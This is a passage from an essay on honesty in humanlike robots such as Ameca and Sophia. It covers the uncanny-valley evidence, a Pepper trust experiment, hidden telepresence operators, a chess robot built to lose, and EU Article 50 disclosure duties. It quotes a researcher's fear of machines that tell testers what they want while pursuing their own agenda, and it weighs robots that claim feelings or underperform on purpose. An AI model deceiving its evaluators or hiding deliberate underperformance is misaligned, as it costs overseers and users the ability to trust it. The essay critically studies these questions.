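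The surveys are the weak part of the evidence, because watching a short clip is very different from sitting opposite a robot, and "acceptable" is a low standard. The finding that nobody was disturbed also looks unusual compared with later work. *Conversations with Andrea* (2025) reviews earlier encounters between museum visitors and androids, including a study in which 37.5% of visitors reported an uncanny feeling.

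Still, the same study found more positive than negative descriptions of the android, which supports Hanson. People can find a robot uncanny and still enjoy meeting it. Experiments that blend robot faces into human ones also give him some support. *Robots with Display Screens* (Broadbent, Kumar et al., 2013) cites work in which the eeriness disappeared once researchers blended the images more carefully, which suggests that poor workmanship causes at least some of the unease. The second peak may also be within reach for some viewers. MacDorman recalls an older man who walked into a room, stood right beside the android and asked where it was.

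So Engineered Arts could probably have made a realistic robot that people liked, and didn't need grey skin just to make people comfortable. Hanson's paper also concedes that people might presume robots that look human are as smart as humans, and be disappointed, which is closer to Jackson's worry. A likeable robot can mislead people in this way just as easily as a creepy one.

### Looking like a machine and behaving like one

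A robot whose skin, joints and plastic skull make it look like a machine can still behave like a person through its gaze, timing, expressions and speech. Engineered Arts made Ameca look more mechanical than Mesmer but made its face move more like a person's. The programmed glance that caused the trouble in Geneva is effective even on a grey face.

A robot can therefore leave the uncanny valley and still seem to feel. During the CES interview, Ameca said that, as a robot, it didn't "feel anything at all". Stealth Optional quotes a viewer who was saddened by this because Ameca "looks like they would be a great friend". The viewer wasn't repelled by Ameca, and its face still suggested a friend even though the viewer apparently believed the denial.

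Broadbent and colleagues came close to testing the effect of skin alone. Their wheeled robot helped 30 people take their blood pressure, once with a humanlike face on its screen, once with a silver face of the same shape, and once with no face. People attributed the most mind to the robot when it had the humanlike face and a moderate amount when it had the silver one. A less human surface therefore seems to weaken the impression of a mind without removing it. But people rated the silver face the eeriest and liked that version least, which is the reverse of what Roe said about Ameca. The eyes may explain this, since the silver face had blank holes where Ameca has realistic eyes.

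Ameca's expressions have limits as well. Schwarz, Spanknebel and colleagues (2026), in *Automated capture and transfer of human facial expressions to humanoid robots*, copied human expressions onto an Ameca with 13 controllable motors in its face and showed photographs to 40 people. Surprise was recognised by 65% of them and fear by 57.5%, compared with 45% for fear on a human face. Only 12.5% recognised anger, about the rate expected from guessing among the seven emotions. This casts further doubt on the anger one reporter saw in Ameca's eyes in Geneva, since people rarely recognised anger even when researchers deliberately tried to reproduce it. Newer versions have more facial motors and may do better. Moving expressions with speech were also easier to recognise than photographs.

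### The Pepper experiment

The 2026 experiment with Pepper separates behaviour from looks more cleanly, because the robot's body stayed the same. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues published it in *Science Robotics* as *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure. The 50 participants were all men, and each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory with either the animated or the motionless robot. A hidden person operated both versions from the same script, though the animated one also murmured "uh-huh" while listening.

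Each man went through three rounds. Each round began with four minutes of small talk and continued with two tasks. In one, he imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items, and the robot argued for a different one. In the other, he ranked five paintings, heard the robot's criticism and could change his mind. The robot behaved sensibly for two rounds and made its mistakes in the third.

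Once the errors began, the robot's influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half. With the animated robot, the errors also increased activity in brain regions that people use to work out what others intend. The researchers didn't see this with the motionless robot. In the animated group, closer coordination between these regions predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust and less influence.

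George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* goes further and says that trust fell "faster and more dramatically" with the expressive robot. In their own article, Ayaz and colleagues describe the difference as one in how the men's brains handled the errors, which is the safer reading. The chain from brain to hormone to behaviour came from exploratory analyses. The errors also came last in the main procedure, when the men may have been tired or fed up, though further checks with a varied order gave a little support in the same direction.

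Pepper has simplified eyes and a touchscreen on its chest, and nobody would mistake it for a person. Yet the men's brains seemed to process the same mistakes as bad manners when it nodded and gestured, but as faults when it kept still. A machine-like look evidently doesn't stop people from responding socially to lifelike movement, whatever they believe about the robot's feelings.

The result may not carry over to Ameca's face. Pepper can't smile or raise an eyebrow, so the experiment tested gestures, nods, gaze and small sounds. Facial expressions might produce a stronger response, or a confused one if people misread them as often as they did in Schwarz and colleagues' study. All the participants were young men, and they spent far longer with the robot than most museum visitors would. In a closer test, Ameca would hold the same conversation with its face moving and with its face still, and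 researchers would then ask people whether they thought it had felt anything.

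## What honesty requires of a humanlike robot

Ameca's bare joints show that it is not a person, but a visitor could still leave with false ideas about whether it feels or understands anything, what it can do, and who or what chose its words. Being honest about one of these doesn't correct false ideas about the others. For example, a robot could truthfully say it is a machine without feelings while a hidden operator supplied every line.

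### Where Jackson stands

Jackson used design to address the risk that people would mistake the robot for a person. He told Wade that the company wanted Ameca to be "very obviously a robot". He was describing one product, though, and in his interviews with Wade, Youd, Bartneck and Allan he doesn't propose that all humanoids should look like machines, or that owners should have to tell people what they are talking to. His own company evidently didn't require a machine-like look, since it was still offering camera eyes for its realistic-skinned Mesmer robots in July 2023, according to Engineered Arts' *Have we cracked AI?*.

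Jackson has said bluntly in interviews that his robots have no feelings or understanding, but his products are less clear about this. Engineered Arts advertises software that keeps the robot's face "shifting naturally between emotional states" as it talks, and Ameca told Quartz that its core purpose included "bridging gaps with empathy and understanding". Few of the people who meet the robot and see it smile will have read the interviews.

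Jackson has criticized other companies for how they present what their robots can do. In the July 2024 podcast he complained about carmakers that showed off humanoids doing "ridiculously silly tasks" on the production line, such as sticking a badge on a finished car. He said a pneumatic piston does that very well, so the demonstration was "performative" and "just show". He also mocked roboticists who say their machine is for search and rescue because nobody wants to argue against saving lives. He was less critical of Tesla because he thought its engineers knew that a humanoid was an inefficient way to automate a factory and were using the factory to train robots for other work.

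The distinction is sound because the same clumsy demonstration can be honest research or a misleading advertisement, depending on what the company lets viewers conclude. Jackson's robots also perform, but a theme park that pays for a show gets what it paid for. The 2021 clip of Ameca and the man's finger is harder to defend by his standard, since viewers couldn't tell whether the reaction was live.

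### Who or what is speaking

Ameca's words can come from a script, a language model or, through telepresence, a person. For years, Engineered Arts sold telepresence under the name TinMan. The company's *TinMan Telepresence*, an older manual, describes how it works. The operator can be anywhere with an internet connection, wears a headset, and sees the view from the robot's camera. When the operator clicks on a visitor's face, the robot holds eye contact with that visitor. The robot's lips move in time with the operator's voice, and buttons trigger gestures and moods.

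A visitor who feels that somebody in there understands them would, for once, be nearly right. The person is just somewhere else.

Engineered Arts' *Telepresence* (2017), which the company updated in December 2018, three years before Ameca, advised operators to start with a joke when a visitor asks how the robot is talking: "I'm using my mouth, silly". If the visitor persists, the operator explains that a person is speaking through the robot, and can add that this person is sitting around the corner. The advice for Mesmer robots also starts with a cheeky answer, but firmly tells operators "do not let people believe this is A.I".

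That is the closest thing to a disclosure rule in the company's guidance, and it's sensible. Its weakness is that visitors hear the explanation only if they ask twice, so a child who laughs at the joke about the mouth and walks away never hears it.

Other company material is less careful. On an undated page, Engineered Arts imagined hotel staff in a call centre running robots at several reception desks. AI would greet guests and check them in, and a person would take over for harder questions, such as what the gluten-free breakfast includes. The company didn't mention telling the guest about the switch. In *Have we cracked AI?* it candidly told readers that if they had enjoyed a great conversation with one of its robots, they might have been talking to a human, though a website is a poor place to disclose this.

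The current manual, Engineered Arts' *Telepresence*, says software can change the operator's voice and that real-time voice cloning is now possible, but it gives no instruction about informing the audience. According to Engineered Arts' *Operational modes*, the coloured status light on the robot's head glows the same cool white for AI conversation and telepresence. A separate colour for telepresence, with a sign explaining it, would be an easy improvement.

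When a language model is speaking, the company and its customers are more forthcoming. After the Geneva press conference, Jackson identified the model. *Ameca AI Interaction Guide*, written for the Museum of the Future in Dubai, calls Ameca a "humanoid AI robot" and asks visitors to put one question at a time and not to switch languages, which also tells them something about its limits. Scripts can make it less clear where the words come from, though. Marshall reports that Ameca delivered a Christmas message on Channel 4 in 2022, covering the war in Ukraine and the death of the Queen, and that AI had generated the text. It was accurate to say that a robot delivered the message, that AI wrote it and that a broadcaster chose to air it.

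Other designers face the same problem. Krol (2026), in *‘Our most advanced Audio-Animatronics in the world’*, describes three small Star Wars characters from Disney that can see, listen and react, although AI doesn't write their script. Someone who gets a well-timed answer from one of them could easily assume AI wrote it. Høystad (2026), in *FIT guidelines*, from a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, advises designers of robots in public spaces to "make human involvement visible". Høystad points out that most people who meet such a robot are not its intended users. They haven't read the manual, and often haven't chosen to meet it.

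### The critics and their targets

Matthias Scheutz, who directs the human-robot interaction programme at Tufts University, told Halpern (2023) in *A New Generation of Robots Seems Increasingly Human* that a robot's resemblance to people can lead them to overestimate its abilities and to feel frustrated and resentful when it falls short. Scheutz has a commercial interest too, since he runs Thinking Robots, whose software goes into a robot that looks like a tablet on a vacuum cleaner.

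His point still holds now that there are good language models. Ameca may now converse as well as its face leads people to expect, but its physical abilities still fall short. A visitor who gets a fluent answer about where the exit is might expect the robot to walk them there, but it can't walk.

Sue Halpern's own objection is that amiable robots like Sophia, Hanson's realistic-skinned robot, are preparing people to welcome more sophisticated and powerful androids into their lives. She concluded this after sharing a stage with Sophia at a festival in Colorado in May 2023 and watching the audience warm to it. That would matter most if those androids turned out to be untrustworthy, and Scheutz told her he feared machines that give testers the answers they want while "developing their own agenda". He said this wasn't science fiction, though he admitted it sounded like it.

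One charmed festival audience is weak evidence for a claim about the whole public. Wright (2026), in *Finally, a Robot Designed to Make Chatting With Mark Zuckerberg Feel Natural*, was unimpressed by a newer robot called Robert, a humanoid in a suit and tie that the Swiss firm RB Labs brought to the AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026. Its face is a screen that switched between Trump, Obama and Zuckerberg, and the firm designed the robot to mimic people's nonverbal facial cues. Wright thought truly humanlike robots were still a long way off. But people who laugh at a clumsy robot can still be won over by a good one, so Halpern may yet be right.

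AI researchers attacked Sophia earlier and more harshly. In January 2018 Yann LeCun, who had built up Facebook's AI research laboratory, responded to a video presented as an interview with the robot. He compared it to stage magic, called it "Potemkin AI" and accused the outlet of taking part in a scam. He objected that the interview format suggested a mind with opinions, when Sophia relied partly on prewritten lines. Ben Goertzel, then chief scientist at Hanson's company, had already conceded that Sophia was nowhere near human-level intelligence. He argued that a smiling face made the public feel such intelligence might be close, which a technical explanation never would. That defence comes very close to admitting that Sophia's presentation was misleading.

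Hanson's reply is better. He told Halpern that Sophia is no different from a character in a book, and that stories can make people more compassionate. Readers do cry over characters without believing that anyone has died, and nobody accuses the novelist of lying. But a novel names its author on the cover, and its characters don't answer the reader. On stage, Sophia said that it loved Hanson, and he said that he loved it too and considered it his daughter. If that was fiction, nobody made clear where it ended. Saudi Arabia had given Sophia citizenship in 2017, which surprised Hanson, but he hadn't renounced it.

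Jackson replies that the connection is the purpose. He asked Halpern how it feels when a machine makes eye contact, recognises your expressions and follows your conversation. Some people might see an art installation, he said, but he saw it as "connecting with people on an emotional level". People's feelings are certainly real. This explains why someone would want to build Ameca, but it doesn't answer Scheutz or Halpern unless people still feel the connection when they know how the robot works. Jackson should expect that they do, since he sells the robot while saying openly that it feels nothing.

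### A grey robot that says it is happy

When Ameca told reporters in Geneva that it was very happy with its situation, nobody there could have mistaken it for a person. If anything was misleading, it was the claim to feel something. The same line would be harmless in a play, but people at a press conference about what robots can do could fairly take it as information.

The robot's owner can add a line to the prompt telling the model not to claim feelings. A flat denial, though, would go further than anyone can yet prove. "The people who built me don't think I have feelings" would be more accurate than either "I'm happy" or "I feel nothing", and it reminds the listener that somebody built the robot. Saying it every time would make the robot a duller exhibit, so a museum might keep it for visitors who seem to be asking seriously.

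Suppose the robot is in a care home, where Jackson has suggested that humanoids could tell stories. Every morning, Ameca tells a resident with dementia that it is happy to see her. Staff explained the robot to her on Monday, but by Wednesday she has forgotten. She might enjoy the greeting, and correcting her each time could be unkind. But she might also skip lunch because she doesn't want to leave the robot alone, or worry at night that it is lonely. She can't check the greeting against what she knows about the robot, as the reporters who were amused by it could.

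So the home can't meet its duty with one explanation at the start. It would do better to remove lines that suggest the robot needs her, such as "I missed you", and to watch how she behaves around it. Having the robot tell a story about a lonely lighthouse keeper is much less risky than having it claim to be lonely.

### A robot that loses at chess

According to Marshall, Jackson planned a board-game robot that would be "not very good at chess" and would lose most of its games, because "the fun is actually just in the participation".

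Building a robot that plays weakly is not dishonest in itself. Chess programs have had difficulty settings for decades, and people happily choose the easy one. It becomes misleading if the person thinks the robot is playing as well as it can, because they then have a false belief about the robot's ability and probably about their own. The robot would reinforce both beliefs if its face frowned over a move that its software chose in order to lose.

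The people who play against Ameca need to know that it is set to lose, and a small sign reading "Ameca plays at beginner level" could tell them. This would spoil the fun only if the fun came from winning, and Jackson says it comes from taking part and talking. He also described the plan openly at a conference, so he doesn't seem to regard it as a secret.

In a care home, the false belief can have effects outside the game. A retired club player who starts winning every afternoon may think his memory is improving. His daughter may think so too, and put off talking to his doctor. Letting him win could still be kind, as when a grandparent loses to a child on purpose, but a grandparent knows the child and can stop when it does harm. Staff and family should at least know that the robot is set to let him win, even if someone who knows him decides not to tell him during the game.

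### The UK principles and the EU's law

In September 2010 two British research councils convened experts in robotics, law, the arts and social science, who wrote five principles for robots. The fourth says designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and that "their machine nature should be transparent". The commentary on it allows a robot to give an impression of intelligence as long as people can find out what it is, and compares finding out to lifting the curtain in *The Wizard of Oz*. It also warns that a manufacturer could invent needs for a robot toy and charge an owner who has grown attached to it to meet them. The fifth principle says people should be able to find out who is responsible for a robot.

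Ameca's looks satisfy the requirement about its machine nature. The image of the curtain implies a further requirement, because Dorothy found a hidden operator behind it. On a fair reading, visitors should be able to learn that someone is speaking through the robot. The principles were never law, and the chess plan and the happy robot would break the fourth one only if somebody was exploiting the people they misled. Whether that is happening is a real question where a customer pays by use, since a lonely resident who can't bear to end a conversation adds to the bill.

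Article 50 of the EU's AI Act includes a duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI. It has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Amendments to the Act moved many duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and gave existing systems until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They didn't postpone the duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI.

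The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots among the systems this duty covers. The duty falls on the provider, so Engineered Arts would have to build the notice into any Ameca it sells in the EU, even though it is now a US company. The notice must come by the start of the first interaction. A spoken greeting saying that the visitor is talking to an AI system would probably be enough, but small print in the terms and conditions would not.

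An exception applies where the AI is obvious to someone who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Jackson's design helps because the guidelines count visible mechanical parts in favour of obviousness. AKOS's *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, guidance from a Slovenian regulator, gives a robot that displays its mechanics as an example. But the Commission wants the exception kept to cases with "almost no doubt left", and says providers can't rely on it where the public includes children, elderly people or others for whom the AI is less obvious. Most science museums, and certainly care homes, serve such a public. Visible mechanical parts might be enough at a trade fair for robotics engineers. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could read the exception more generously.

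The Commission expects elderly and other vulnerable people to receive periodic reminders as well as the first notice. The robot must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks what it is or seems likely to be confused.

The same article requires an owner who uses AI to infer people's feelings from their faces to tell them. Jackson told Youd that his robots are aware of people's facial expressions, and according to the 2018 advice to operators, the robots could estimate whether someone was happy, sad, angry or surprised. A museum that switched on such a feature would need a notice about that too.

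Article 50 requires disclosure of AI, so it mostly doesn't cover telepresence. In the imagined hotel, the guest must learn that AI produced the greeting, but nobody has to say when a person takes over. The article also doesn't require the chess robot to reveal that it is playing badly on purpose. A care home's Ameca could tell a resident every morning and again at lunch that it is an AI system, and still tell her that it had missed her.
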